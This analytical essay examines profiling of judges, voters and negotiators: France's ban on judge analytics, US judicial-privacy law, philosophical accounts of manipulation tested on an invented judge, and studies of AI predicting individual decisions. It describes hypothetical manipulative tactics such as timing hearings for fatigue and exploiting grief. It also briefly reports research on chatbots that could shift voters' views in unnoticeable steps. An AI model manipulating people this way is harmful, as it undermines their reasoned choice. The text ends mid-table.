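Judges exercise public power, and some faults in how they use it appear only when their decisions are compared. Suppose two judges on the same court each decide 500 similar asylum claims, and one rejects 90% while the other rejects 30%. Each decision may look reasonable on its own, and a court of appeal sees only a few of them, one at a time. Only someone who sorts the decisions by judge will notice that the outcome depends on which judge hears the claim.

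Writing in Verfassungsblog, Langford and Madsen place such comparisons in a long scholarly tradition. Legal scholars have for centuries thought it their duty to criticize judgments that make the law inconsistent, and American academics have specialized in judicial behavior since the 1940s. A ban that covers research stops the people most likely to count carefully and publish the results. Langford and Madsen add that such work does draw legal threats, as one of them had already been threatened with defamation proceedings over an index of investment arbitrators who also act as counsel.

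Langford and Madsen do not deny that judges need some protection. The European Court of Human Rights lets states shield judges from "destructive attacks that are essentially unfounded", and they give the example of the *Daily Mail* front page that called British judges "Enemies of the People". A rejection rate from a large random sample is not that kind of attack. They also observe that judges in many countries have tolerated this research for decades. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since judges can tolerate scrutiny and still move their decisions toward the average because of it, as the French unions fear.

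French deputies from opposed parties made the accountability argument in June 2026, when the National Assembly voted to keep judges' names in published decisions. Josserand, Allisio and colleagues (2026), of the far-right National Rally, argued in *Amendement N° 387* that the public must be able to identify judges because they rule in the name of the French people and have a personal power of judgment that ordinary civil servants lack. They thought anonymity would weaken trust in judges, who in their view already answer to nobody.

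On the left, K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) argued in *Amendement N° 26* that citizens, journalists and independent researchers would lose information, while private companies with money could keep their own databases or reconstruct what was missing. Houlié (2026), in *Amendement N° 6*, called judicial data a common good that private interests should not capture. He added that lawyers need to analyze past decisions if the law is to be predictable and the defense effective.

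All three amendments opposed hiding judges' names, but none proposed repealing the 2019 ban on using those names to profile judges. Their reasons also bear on the ban, though. If judges must be identifiable because they have personal discretion, a long series of their decisions is the best evidence of how they use it. And a rich firm that builds a private database gains an advantage whether or not the official version includes names.

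Published aggregates might be enough for public scrutiny, without individual profiles. After France passed its ban, the legal analytics company Prédictice expected to analyze courts instead of individual judges, according to ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*. But an average for a whole court can hide important differences between judges. If two judges hear equal numbers of claims, and one rejects 90% while the other rejects 10%, their court has the same average as one where both reject half.

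A table that lists judges as A, B and C would show how much they differ without naming anyone. That would be enough for a legislature deciding whether the law is too vague, or for a court president who knows which judge each letter stands for, but not for a litigant who wants a judge removed for bias. Another reader of the Verfassungsblog article pointed out that any reasoned request for removal has to analyze how the judge behaves.

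The accountability argument supports publication much more than it supports private profiles. A law firm that learns from a proprietary database that a judge favors landlords will probably use this for its landlord clients and keep quiet about it, so the public gains nothing. Vendors' best reply is that they pay to collect records no university has gathered, and that researchers could use them too if given access.

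### Protecting the judge's home

The United States has dealt with the danger to judges separately from the analysis of their rulings. In July 2020 a gunman dressed as a delivery driver went to the home of Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and badly wounded her husband. He was a lawyer who had argued a case before her, and he had found her address in online directories. *Judicial Security in the Data Economy* (Ciolli, 2026) recounts how Congress responded in December 2022 with the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act.

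The Act protects certain personal details about federal judges and their close families, including home addresses, private telephone numbers, license plates, full dates of birth and the schools their children attend. Government agencies may not post these details. Data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, may not knowingly sell them. Anyone else who has put the details online must remove them within 72 hours of a written request, unless the details are part of a news story or other speech on a matter of public concern.

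A company that sells judge analytics might well meet the definition of a data broker. But the list contains nothing about how a judge rules, and the Act says it must not be read "to impair access to decisions and opinions" of federal judges. The Act therefore bars selling a judge's home address but not publishing the judge's grant rate.

This division makes sense if the fear is violence. The man who attacked Judge Salas's family had been in her court and could resent her without any statistics, but he needed an address to find them. The Act does little about the other French concerns, such as judges shifting their rulings toward the average or plaintiffs shopping for a court. It also leaves much personal information unprotected. Trellis's judge reports include political affiliations, which are not on the Act's list, and the federal Act does not cover state judges.

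Its practical effect is uncertain. Only officials of the federal courts can seek enforcement, through the Department of Justice, and Ciolli knew of no publicized action more than three years after the Act passed. State versions have produced far more litigation. New Jersey lets judges and others sue for at least $1,000 per violation or transfer the claim to someone else who will sue. Its supreme court rejected a journalist's free-speech challenge in June 2025. That September, a federal court struck down part of West Virginia's law, which imposed liability even if no one had first asked for the information to be removed.

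Ciolli, who works for the chief justice of the Virgin Islands, believes all these laws are constitutional because they regulate trade in sensitive data without restricting scrutiny of judges' decisions. That argument would not apply to a French-style ban, which prohibits such scrutiny.

### Voters and negotiators

The arguments from preparation and equal access also apply to campaigns and negotiators. Canvassers have long written down which voters care about schools and which about taxes. A chatbot could let a candidate for county office hold conversations that once required a national campaign's staff. A small company without an experienced negotiator could use a model of the other side to compensate. Judge analytics already helps negotiators indirectly. In a promotional piece, Above the Law's *Key Reasons To Use Litigation Analytics*, a law firm partner said that estimates of when and how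 a judge will rule show who has leverage in settlement talks.

American constitutional law gives the practice some protection. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of what each doctor prescribes to market drugs to that doctor. Other speakers could use the same records, for instance to promote generic drugs, and the Court ruled against the law because it burdened particular speakers and a particular message. On Ciolli's narrow reading, the records themselves were not speech, but the Constitution protected a speaker's use of them to create a message. Fitting a message to a known person is such a use, so a law that forbade only campaigns or only salespeople to do it could face the same objection.

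The comparison with judges is weaker on the question of whether profiling voters is legitimate. Voters are not public officials, and ballots are secret so that nobody can hold voters to account. The argument from accountability therefore does not justify campaigns profiling individual voters. The data also differ, because a judge's rulings are official acts, while a voter's worries about rent or illness are private until someone collects them.

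A courtroom also has protections that a text message lacks. The opposing lawyer hears the tailored argument and can answer it, the judge may have to give reasons, and a higher court can reverse the decision. A rival campaign may never see what a chatbot told a particular voter. Giving both campaigns the same software is fairer to the campaigns, but it doesn't protect the voter, because both can then profile them.

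Negotiation falls somewhere in between. Two companies with lawyers can study each other on fairly equal terms, but a tenant usually cannot study a landlord's software. It also matters what a party learns from the profile. A buyer who learns that the seller badly needs quick payment can offer it in return for a lower price, and both may be better off. If the buyer instead learns the lowest price the seller would accept, any gain comes entirely at the seller's expense.

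## The case for judging the means of influence

The third position on modeling decision-makers is that each use of a profile should be judged by how it influences the person, because the same profile can serve a fair deal or a one-sided one. On this view, a profile is neither right nor wrong until somebody uses it. French law forbids profiling a judge regardless of the intended use, while the argument from ordinary preparation would allow it just as broadly.

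An invented case makes it easier to compare uses. Judge Lind has to decide whether a builder broke a contract by finishing a hospice four months late. The hospice's lawyer has an AI system compile a profile of her from opinions, hearing transcripts and press coverage. The lawyer could then:

- cite the decisions on contract deadlines that Judge Lind has found convincing before;
- write the brief the way she likes it, short and with the key dates on the first page;
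- ask for the last hearing of the day, because the profile suggests that she is tired by then and asks fewer questions;
- describe a dying patient in words chosen to remind her of her husband, who died last year;
- let her know that an embarrassing fact about her past will come out if she rules for the builder.

Most lawyers would probably accept the citations and the short brief, and be appalled by the threat. Finding a test that explains these reactions and also settles the cases in between is harder. The law professor Cass Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, recommends asking separately what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified anyway. Philosophers disagree about all three questions.

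### Reasons, tricks and threats

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, define three kinds of influence by AI systems in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. People can in theory resist both, but coercion relies on incentives they cannot reasonably resist, such as an immediate threat of violence.

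These definitions concern the process of influence, and a fair process can still produce a bad outcome. Someone may have good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Similarly, honest citations could lead Judge Lind to the wrong result if nobody in the courtroom knows about a more recent decision.

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may explain the proven benefits of exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. The hospice's lawyer could do something similar by citing sound precedents and invoking the dying patient in the same brief. Any test therefore has to apply to each part of a message separately.

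They also accept that good reasoning makes use of relevant emotions, so an appeal to feeling is not in itself manipulation. Their definition does not settle when such an appeal becomes exploitation, and the philosophical accounts differ on this.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes manipulation as covertly influencing a person's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. Some weaknesses are common to nearly everyone, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Others belong to one person, such as a recent grief, and an individual profile can reveal them.

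It is not obvious how much has to be in the open. If a government puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Defenders of the account answer that people only need to be able to rely on their usual assumptions. Smokers can guess that health officials want to scare them out of smoking. But if alcohol companies had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would have been hidden.

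Judge Lind knows that lawyers read a judge's past opinions and choose their precedents accordingly, so she would hardly be surprised to learn that software had chosen these. But she does not suspect that a request for a four o'clock hearing has anything to do with her energy level. As judges learn what such software can do, their assumptions will change and some uses that are now hidden will no longer be, but it would be strange if that alone made those uses acceptable.

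Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation is often open, and borrows several cases from other philosophers. A father who does not want his adult daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. An employee openly tempts a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic to drink, so that the colleague will lose a promotion. Both cases look like manipulation even though the influence is not hidden.

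Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that the targets kept control of their decisions. If the daughter could not resist the pressure, her father coerced her. If she could have resisted but gave in, she acted on a bad reason, but the decision was still hers. This reply is fairly convincing for the daughter but much less so for the alcoholic colleague, because the rival deliberately exploited a known weakness and knowing about the plan gave the colleague little protection.

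Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. On this account, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride has not manipulated anyone if the buyer sees through it, however hard he tried. Defenders can answer that a practice is manipulative if a reasonable person would expect it to succeed, even when it fails in a particular case. They need some such answer for cases that involve profiles, because profiles are often wrong. The lawyer's request still deserves condemnation even if Judge Lind is as sharp at four o'clock as at ten.

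### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation without requiring secrecy. He compares a manipulator to someone adjusting the psychological levers of belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move one of these levers away from what they believe is its ideal setting.

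One of Noggle's examples resembles the case of the bereaved judge. Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack brings up her job so that she will become anxious and give in. Her worry is reasonable and Jack tells no lies, but the worry is irrelevant to whose family they should visit. Judge Lind's grief is just as irrelevant to whether the builder missed a binding deadline.

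The same technique can be harmless when it moves someone in the right direction. Noggle does not consider it manipulative to describe starving children vividly so that the listener gives their suffering its proper weight. If Judge Lind had to decide how much the delay had made patients suffer, the lawyer could describe that suffering vividly. But if the lawyer chose details to match her husband's death, the description would still be an appeal to her own loss.

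Noggle judges influence by the influencer's own idea of what is ideal, so on his account sincere people cannot be manipulators. The philosopher Gillian Brock raised the case of an advertiser who uses non-rational methods but sincerely believes in the message. Noggle replies that this advertiser is not a manipulator, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not a liar. Sincere influencers may still be doing something wrong, and a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear may be worse than one who only pretends. The reply is consistent, but it has an awkward consequence for the case of Judge Lind. A lawyer who honestly thinks that she quibbles too much when fresh, and sees cases more clearly when tired, could ask for the late hearing without acting manipulatively.

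Courtroom advocacy raises the opposite difficulty, because lawyers regularly argue for conclusions they privately doubt. If the hospice's lawyer thinks the builder ought to win, then under Noggle's test every citation seems to count as an attempt to lead the judge astray. A reasonable answer is that everyone in court understands that a lawyer's argument is not a statement of personal belief.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls Noggle's account the most influential but rejects it. Noggle now words the idea differently, and *Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. Under this definition, the lawyer's sincerity seems to matter less than whether tiredness or grief leads Judge Lind into a mistake.

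### How much reflection is enough

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) counts an attempt to influence someone as manipulation if it does not "sufficiently engage" the person's ability to reflect and deliberate. Manipulation is a matter of degree, ranging from subliminal advertising, which clearly qualifies, through a vivid presentation about a mortgage, which may be a borderline case, to a deer warning sign, which clearly does not qualify. The definition needs the word "sufficiently" because people influence one another unreflectively all the time, and without it even a friend's recommendation in a cheerful voice would count as manipulation.

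One of Sunstein's harder cases is a health campaign which warns that people who ignore its advice will triple their risk of dying from heart disease. If the risk rises from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000, the warning is true but much more frightening than the plain figures. He thinks this is mild manipulation, though it might be justified if it saved many lives. The hospice's lawyer could do the same by telling Judge Lind that complaints about the builder had tripled, when they had risen from one to three.

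Sunstein also suggests a practical sign of manipulation, which is that people who learn the full story feel betrayed and ask why they were not allowed to decide for themselves. Judge Lind would probably feel this way about the hearing time but not about the precedents.

Critics object that "sufficiently" hides a value judgment. Suppose the police trick a kidnapper into releasing a hostage. If the trick was justified, perhaps the police engaged the kidnapper's capacity for reflection as much as they should have, and so there was no manipulation. Sunstein answers that the word refers to how much reflection took place, not whether the influence was justified, so the police did manipulate the kidnapper and were right to do so.

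Barnhill (2016), in *I'd Like to Teach the World to Think*, raises a more difficult objection. Some good responses involve no reflection, and a manipulator can corrupt them by supplying bad inputs. Judge Lind might reasonably rely on her immediate impression of a witness. If the profile lists the mannerisms she tends to trust and the lawyer coaches a witness to display them, the lawyer gives her a false impression without making her reflect any less. Sunstein had already conceded in a footnote that his definition may not cover such cases.

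Sunstein has since changed his wording. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he describes manipulation as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. As an example, he tells the interviewer how crushed he will be if readers dislike his book, and mentions his two children and two dogs. The joke is an open guilt trip, so he evidently still thinks manipulation can be open, although "trickery" is an odd word for pressure everyone can see.

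### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's account, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose their method without caring whether it will show the person any reasons for doing so. He would ask whether they would have chosen the same method even if it revealed no reasons. For example, the designers of a meditation app might choose to send reminders because they show users why a pause would do them good, or because they keep people using the app. The reminders are manipulative only in the second case.

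This account fits AI systems particularly well. Suppose the hospice's lawyer tells a model to write whatever brief is most likely to win before Judge Lind, and files the result unchanged. The brief happens to contain only sound, relevant precedents. Nobody tried to mislead her, so the lawyer did not manipulate her under Noggle's test. Under Klenk's test the lawyer did act manipulatively, because he or she would have filed a brief about the judge's dead husband just as readily. That seems too harsh on a good brief, but it is a fair criticism of the procedure, which includes no check on what kind of influence the model selects.

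An obvious objection is that this makes almost everyone a manipulator. Most sellers do not care whether an advertisement shows buyers what reasons they have to buy, and parents often find it easier to distract a small child than to explain. Klenk accepts this and thinks manipulation should be a neutral description that leaves open whether a particular case is wrong. Cohen (2025) also argues that manipulation is often morally bad but not inherently so. By contrast, El-Sayed and colleagues report a common view that manipulation is always wrong to some extent, though other considerations can outweigh that wrong.

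Judging profiles by Klenk's definition therefore requires a second test to separate harmful manipulation from the ordinary kind. Loss of autonomy, the obvious candidate, may not work. Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that people can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical research could show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

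### The five uses compared

The table shows whether each use of Judge Lind's profile would count as manipulation under the four accounts.

| Use of the profile | Hidden influence | Leading astray | Too little reflection | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing precedents | No | No, if the lawyer thinks they are relevant | No | No, if the lawyer chose them to show her a reason |
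| Preferred format | No | No | No | No, if the lawyer chose it to make the reasons clearer |
| Hearing when she is tired | Yes | Yes, unless the lawyer sincerely thinks she judges better then | Yes, to some degree | Yes |
| Her bereavement | Only if she does not notice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threat of exposure | No, coercion | No, coercion | No, coercion | Perhaps, since coercion may be a kind of manipulation |

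All four agree that a profile can have legitimate uses, so profiling a judge is not always manipulation. They also all object to the lawyer requesting a late hearing when the judge will be tired, at least when the lawyer knows that fatigue will make her decide less well. None would object if the lawyer wanted the late hearing because a witness was arriving by train, although the request might be identical.

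Even the harmless uses can become manipulative. Suppose the profile indicates that Judge Lind rarely reads footnotes, and the lawyer puts the strongest precedent for the builder in a footnote. This matches her preferred format but makes her less likely to consider a relevant reason, so it counts as manipulation on every account of manipulation.

The main disagreement is about grief. Judge Lind may realize at once why the lawyer is describing this particular patient, resent it, and still be affected by it. According to the hidden-influence account, she has been openly pressured and has kept control of her decision. The other accounts are more plausible here, because noticing an appeal to grief does not stop the grief.

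Under the definitions from El-Sayed and colleagues, the bereavement passage would count as manipulation, because manipulation does not have to be secret. The late hearing is less clear, because the definitions depend on what a text is likely to convince people of, and a scheduling request contains no argument about the contract. A laboratory that tested only whether a model's text was manipulative could miss the scheduling request.

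### Pressure and coercion

A threat works because the victim understands it. If the lawyer threatens to expose Judge Lind, she can weigh the danger accurately, and she may be reasoning soundly when she gives in. Noggle distinguishes changing a person's circumstances, which is like herding cattle, from influencing the person from the inside, which is like riding a horse, and blackmail is closer to the first.

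A rule that bans only manipulation might therefore not cover the worst item on the list. For the same reason, saying that an act is not manipulation is a poor defense of it.

Much real pressure falls between the two. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail among ordinary tactics of manipulation. In emotional blackmail, someone makes clear that refusal will mean sulking or the end of a friendship. The target knows what is happening and could refuse. A lawyer might remark to Judge Lind that the local newspaper keeps a count of her rulings against charities. The remark is open and may be true, and she can ignore it, but its only purpose is to make one ruling more uncomfortable than the other. French judges fear that published statistics will put this kind of pressure on them, even when nobody mentions the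 statistics in court.

### Proving how someone used a profile

Several of these accounts depend on what the influencer was thinking, which is hard to prove. In Noggle's example, Smith makes Jones angry. To know whether Smith acted manipulatively, an observer would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle concludes that teaching people to feel guilty about manipulation is more promising than punishing them for it. Guilt may be enough among friends and families, but the difficulty of proving manipulation is a serious weakness in a rule for law firms and campaigns.

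AI may make intent easier to prove. A lawyer who asks a model when Judge Lind is least attentive leaves a written record of the intention, unlike one who relies on memory. But the builder's lawyer would not normally see that conversation, and a regulator would need legal power to obtain it. Sunstein's standard requires less guessing about intent, because the test is whether the influence actually engaged the person's reflection enough. He too, however, reserves the word "manipulation" for intentional influence.

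Judging only the means of influence also leaves out harms that do not involve influencing the decision-maker. A plaintiff who uses profiles to pick a favorable court has not manipulated any judge. The test does not cover how someone obtained the data either. In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein recalls that people who answered questions for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica also gave it access to data about their Facebook friends. Those friends would have had a grievance even if the company had never sent them a message. Supporters of the third position therefore still need rules about privacy and how courts assign cases.

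### The same uses for a voter and a negotiator

A campaign that sends a voter honest evidence on a subject the voter cares about, in a short message in the voter's first language, is using rational persuasion. Sending that message at two in the morning, because the profile suggests that the voter is lonely and impulsive at that hour, resembles the request for a late hearing.

Appeals to grief are harder to judge when they target voters. If a woman's father died while waiting for an operation, she may reasonably let hospital waiting lists decide her vote, and no law limits her reasons for voting. A campaign message about waiting lists becomes more suspect if the campaign exaggerates the candidate's influence over hospitals or times the message for the week of the funeral.

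Manipulation can also work on voters who reason well. Suppose a candidate with no religious belief fills messages to devout voters with Bible verses so they will think he shares their values. They draw a sensible conclusion from a false impression, so the trick depends on their reasoning instead of bypassing it. However, Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do, so a reminder to a supporter who already meant to vote would not qualify.

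El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply and shift a person's views in steps too small to notice. Humans can review only a fraction of these conversations.

In a negotiation, market prices that the other side trusts are the equivalent of precedents, and a clear summary of terms is the equivalent of format. Dragging out talks until the other side is exhausted exploits tiredness, and mentioning a counterpart's recent divorce to unsettle them exploits grief. Threats need more care because some are legitimate. A buyer may threaten to walk away, since any buyer may refuse a deal, but threatening to reveal the seller's affair is blackmail.

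The software purchase that Justin Daniels described shows that whether a friendly remark is manipulative can depend on its sincerity. The company's lawyer opened by expressing appreciation for the progress so far. If the lawyer meant it, the vendor's counsel learned something true and relevant. If the lawyer was pretending in order to soften up the vendor's counsel, Noggle would call it manipulation.

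### Why the office matters

A shopper's decision is the shopper's own business, but Judge Lind owes both parties a ruling based on lawful reasons. If the hospice wins because its lawyer played on the judge's grief, the builder has not received a fair ruling, whether or not she minds.

The four accounts mainly describe a wrong to the person whose decision is influenced. Sunstein's welfare argument, for instance, is that people usually know best what is good for them and should be free to choose it. That explains why it is wrong to trick shoppers, but judges are not supposed to pursue their own good when they rule. Sunstein also holds that consent can justify manipulation. A smoker desperate to quit might agree to be manipulated, but Judge Lind cannot consent on the builder's behalf.

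Some open and truthful influence is also improper because she is a judge. Suppose the lawyer tells her that a senior politician supports the hospice and that ruling for it would help her chances of promotion. If this is true, she has accurate information about her own interests and plenty of time to consider it, so the lawyer may not be manipulating her. The appeal is still corrupt, because a judge may not decide a case on that basis. Similarly, offering a judge money is bribery, even though it is the normal way to change a negotiator's mind.

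Judging an influence therefore requires asking whether it works through reasons that the person can assess, and whether the person's role allows them to act on those reasons. Sunstein acknowledges part of this when he writes that how we should judge manipulation depends on what people expect of particular roles. People know, for example, that a car company wants to sell cars. Noggle thinks that friendships contain an implicit agreement not to manipulate. Lawyers in court are bound by a similar agreement, because judges listen to them on the understanding that they will argue from the evidence and the law.

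Negotiators have no such understanding. They expect the other side to hide its lowest acceptable price, open with an ambitious demand and look for signs of impatience, and they do the same. A profile that helps with these tactics gives one side an advantage without breaking any shared expectation. That does not excuse lying or using a counterpart's divorce against them, which few people accept as part of bargaining.

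A negotiator may also be deciding for someone else. If a company's representative concedes too much at midnight, the company bears the loss, much as the builder does when Judge Lind is too tired to ask questions. But the company can require its own approval before any deal becomes final, or send a second person to the talks, while the builder has no comparable control over the judge.

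## How well AI predicts a particular person

The gain from knowing a person depends partly on q, how often a profile correctly predicts what kind of argument suits that person. Researchers rarely measure q directly, because records show what someone decided, not which argument would have changed the decision. Instead they measure how often a model predicts a ruling or a survey answer. These scores are a rough guide to q only if the reader also knows how well a model would do with no information about the person.

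### French custody rulings

Judges leave better records of their decisions than most people do, and a detailed test of models of individual judges comes from France. For *The Judge Variable*, Guillaume Zambrano, who teaches law at Nîmes University, collected appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors a judge may consider, such as the child's wishes and any violence between the parents, but gives no rule for weighing them, so a judge's own tendencies can affect the ruling.

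The data cover 18,937 rulings from 10,306 cases, because each child in a family gets a separate ruling. A language model, Llama 3.3, reduced each case to 31 facts, such as what each parent had asked for, whether a parent had a history of abuse and who lived near the school. Zambrano then used three standard machine-learning methods to predict from these facts whether the child would live with the mother, with the father or alternately with each. Zambrano trained separate models for the 13 presiding judges who had more than 300 rulings each, and a general model on the other judges' 11,975 rulings, setting aside a fifth of the rulings in each group for testing.

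The best one-judge model reached an F1 score of 92.85%, and the best general model reached 82.63%. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's predictions of an outcome that are correct, and recall, the share of actual instances of that outcome that the model correctly predicts.

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

Zambrano calculated F1 for each of the three outcomes and took the unweighted average, so shared custody, which makes up about a tenth of rulings, counts as much as custody for the mother, which makes up two thirds.

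The model scored highest on a judge whom Zambrano calls Orillon, getting 60 of 63 test rulings right. In all three mistakes, it predicted shared custody for a child whom Orillon had placed with the mother. Its F1 was 96% for mothers, 100% for fathers and 82% for shared custody, where seven of its ten predictions were right. The average of the three is 92.85%. A model that always answered "mother" would have gotten about 65% of these rulings right, but its average F1 would be only 26% because it would score zero on the other two outcomes.

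### What the judge's identity adds

The ten-point gap between the two best scores exaggerates the value of knowing the judge. The best one-judge score is the highest of 78 (13 judges, three methods and two runs), all from small test sets, so it is probably partly due to luck. In the second run, which balanced the training data slightly differently, the same method got 57 of Orillon's rulings right instead of 60, and F1 fell to 86.54%.

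The scores also come from different cases. Zambrano tested Orillon's model on Orillon's rulings and the general model on 2,376 rulings by other judges. One of the 13 judges placed the child with the mother in 58% of rulings and another in 75%, so some judges' cases may be easier to predict than others'.

Zambrano also ran the general model on each judge's test cases, which allows a fairer comparison. The judge's own model scored higher than the general one for all 13 judges with one method, and for nine of the 13 with each of the other two. The average lead was between three and six points of F1, depending on the method. For Orillon, the general model scored higher, at 88.59% to 86.54%, with the method that had produced the record score.

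Even the smaller lead may be too large, because siblings in one case have the same parents and often get the same ruling. If one child's ruling is in the training data and a sibling's is in the test set, the model can do well by matching the family, without learning anything about the judge. Zambrano does not report keeping siblings together. Each judge's test set is exactly a fifth of that judge's rulings, rounded up, which is the size a random split of individual rulings produces. A split by family would usually give a different size. Under a random split, a test child with one sibling has about a four-in-five chance of having that sibling in the training data.

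Only a judge's own model gets this help on that judge's test cases, because the general model was trained on other judges' families. Splitting the data by case would remove the problem. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones would be better still, because litigants need to predict future rulings.

If judges have distinct patterns, a model of one judge should do worse on another's cases, and it usually does. With random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, the model of a judge in Nancy scored 83.5% on that judge's own cases and an average of 76% on those of the other 12. But for seven of the 13 judges, at least one other judge's random-forest model did better than the judge's own. The model of a judge in Besançon scored 92% on the cases of a judge on the island of Réunion, whose own model scored 85%. For two judges who had both sat in Caen, swapping their models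 barely reduced accuracy, so part of what looks like a judge's habit may be the practice of the court.

Predictions of custody rulings depend mostly on the facts of the case. When Zambrano removed the parents' requests and the child's wishes from the data, F1 fell by 10 to 30 points. Removing the information on abuse, neglect and fitness as a parent made little difference. French civil judges may rule only on what the parties ask for, so if just one parent wants the child to live with them, the result is largely settled whoever presides. Benesty, who built SupraLegem, had said that judges' names added nothing to the kind of search his site performed. Knowing the judge's identity does seem to improve predictions of custody rulings, though probably by less than six points.

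To comply with the French ban on profiling judges, Zambrano separated the part of each decision that names the judge from the part that states the result. The software replaced each name with a seven-letter French word, such as Orillon, and only then linked the pseudonym to the outcome through the file name, so no real name ever appeared next to a result. It is uncertain whether a French court would accept this, because the ban covers any reuse of names that has the effect of analyzing judges' practices, and nobody can sort rulings by judge without using the names. Zambrano also published each pseudonym's city, years of service in the data and number of cases, so a colleague could probably guess who some of the judges are.

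### Supreme Court justices

Political scientists have tried for decades to predict the decisions of the US Supreme Court. Zambrano collected results showing that a model from 2004 was right 75% of the time, and one from 2017, tested on 28,000 cases, was right 70% of the time. The 2017 model did only slightly better than always predicting a win for the side that appealed, which is right nearly 68% of the time because the Court mostly takes cases in which it sees a plausible reason to reverse.

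In *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court*, Dickinson (2023) modeled justices' votes using the questions they asked in nearly 1,400 cases argued and decided between 1998 and 2015. Earlier researchers had found that justices tend to ask more questions of the side they will vote against. Dickinson therefore included the number of questions each justice asked each side, along with how early they came, how friendly they sounded and which phrases they contained. These questions may help a journalist forecast the vote, but they come too late for an advocate preparing for the hearing.

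Some published scores are high because the text given to the model reveals the outcome. Models of France's Cour de cassation, its highest court for civil and criminal cases, have scored 97% or more. Zambrano points out that this court uses one set phrase to introduce the appealing side's argument when it rejects an appeal and another when it overturns a judgment, so a model given the decision can detect the result from the phrase without predicting anything. Systems trained on a judge's published opinions run the same risk, because the judge wrote each opinion, including its summary of the facts, after deciding the case.

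Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, designed a test in which general knowledge of outcomes cannot raise the score. They turned 110 Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent, into yes-or-no questions. Ten AI models then had to identify the answer given by the justice who wrote one of the opinions. The two justices in each case always disagreed, so a model with no information about the justice has to treat both alike and will be right exactly half the time.

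The researchers then added a profile of the justice that left out the name. They had each model rate the justice's earlier opinions on 14 contrasts, such as whether the opinion follows the text of a law or its purpose, and averaged the ratings. With the profile, accuracy rose from 50% to 61.7% on average. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%, and the weakest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, 51.5%. One of the 14 contrasts is close to conservative versus liberal. Without it, the average gain was still about 10 points, although several of the other contrasts surely overlap with politics too.

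Predicting which of two opposing lines of reasoning a justice will adopt is close to what q measures. If the suitable argument works 30 percentage points better than the other, a q of 61.7% gains the advocate about 3.5 points, and a q of 71.2% gains about 6.

The models had probably seen many of these cases in training. Without a profile, they gave the majority's answer 91% of the time, far more often than the facts alone would explain. Remembering the outcomes made them worse at predicting dissenters, whose votes they got right only 41% of the time even with a profile. Memory may also have helped them, if a model recognized a justice from the profile and recalled the justice's vote. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate recall from reasoning. The test also excludes unanimous cases, where votes are presumably easier to predict.

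### Digital twins and the most common answer

Most people have not published hundreds of reasoned decisions. To predict these people, researchers build digital twins, which are language models given one real person's data and asked to answer as that person would.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the most favorable results. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview, their answers to other survey questions, or both, and had it predict the answers they had held back. They removed test questions that overlapped heavily with the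 interview. In the 2026 revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the model was right 72.8% of the time when it had both kinds of data.

When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by this figure to get its normalized accuracy, which here is 72.8 / 79.5, or 92%.

Much of a twin's score has nothing to do with the individual, because on many questions most people give the same answer (the base-rate problem). Always picking the most common answer in the sample would give an accuracy of 59.3%, or 75% when normalized. A better measure is how much of the gap between this baseline and the person's own consistency, 79.5%, a twin closes. The gap is 20.2 points, and the best twins close 13.5 of them, or two thirds.

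| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
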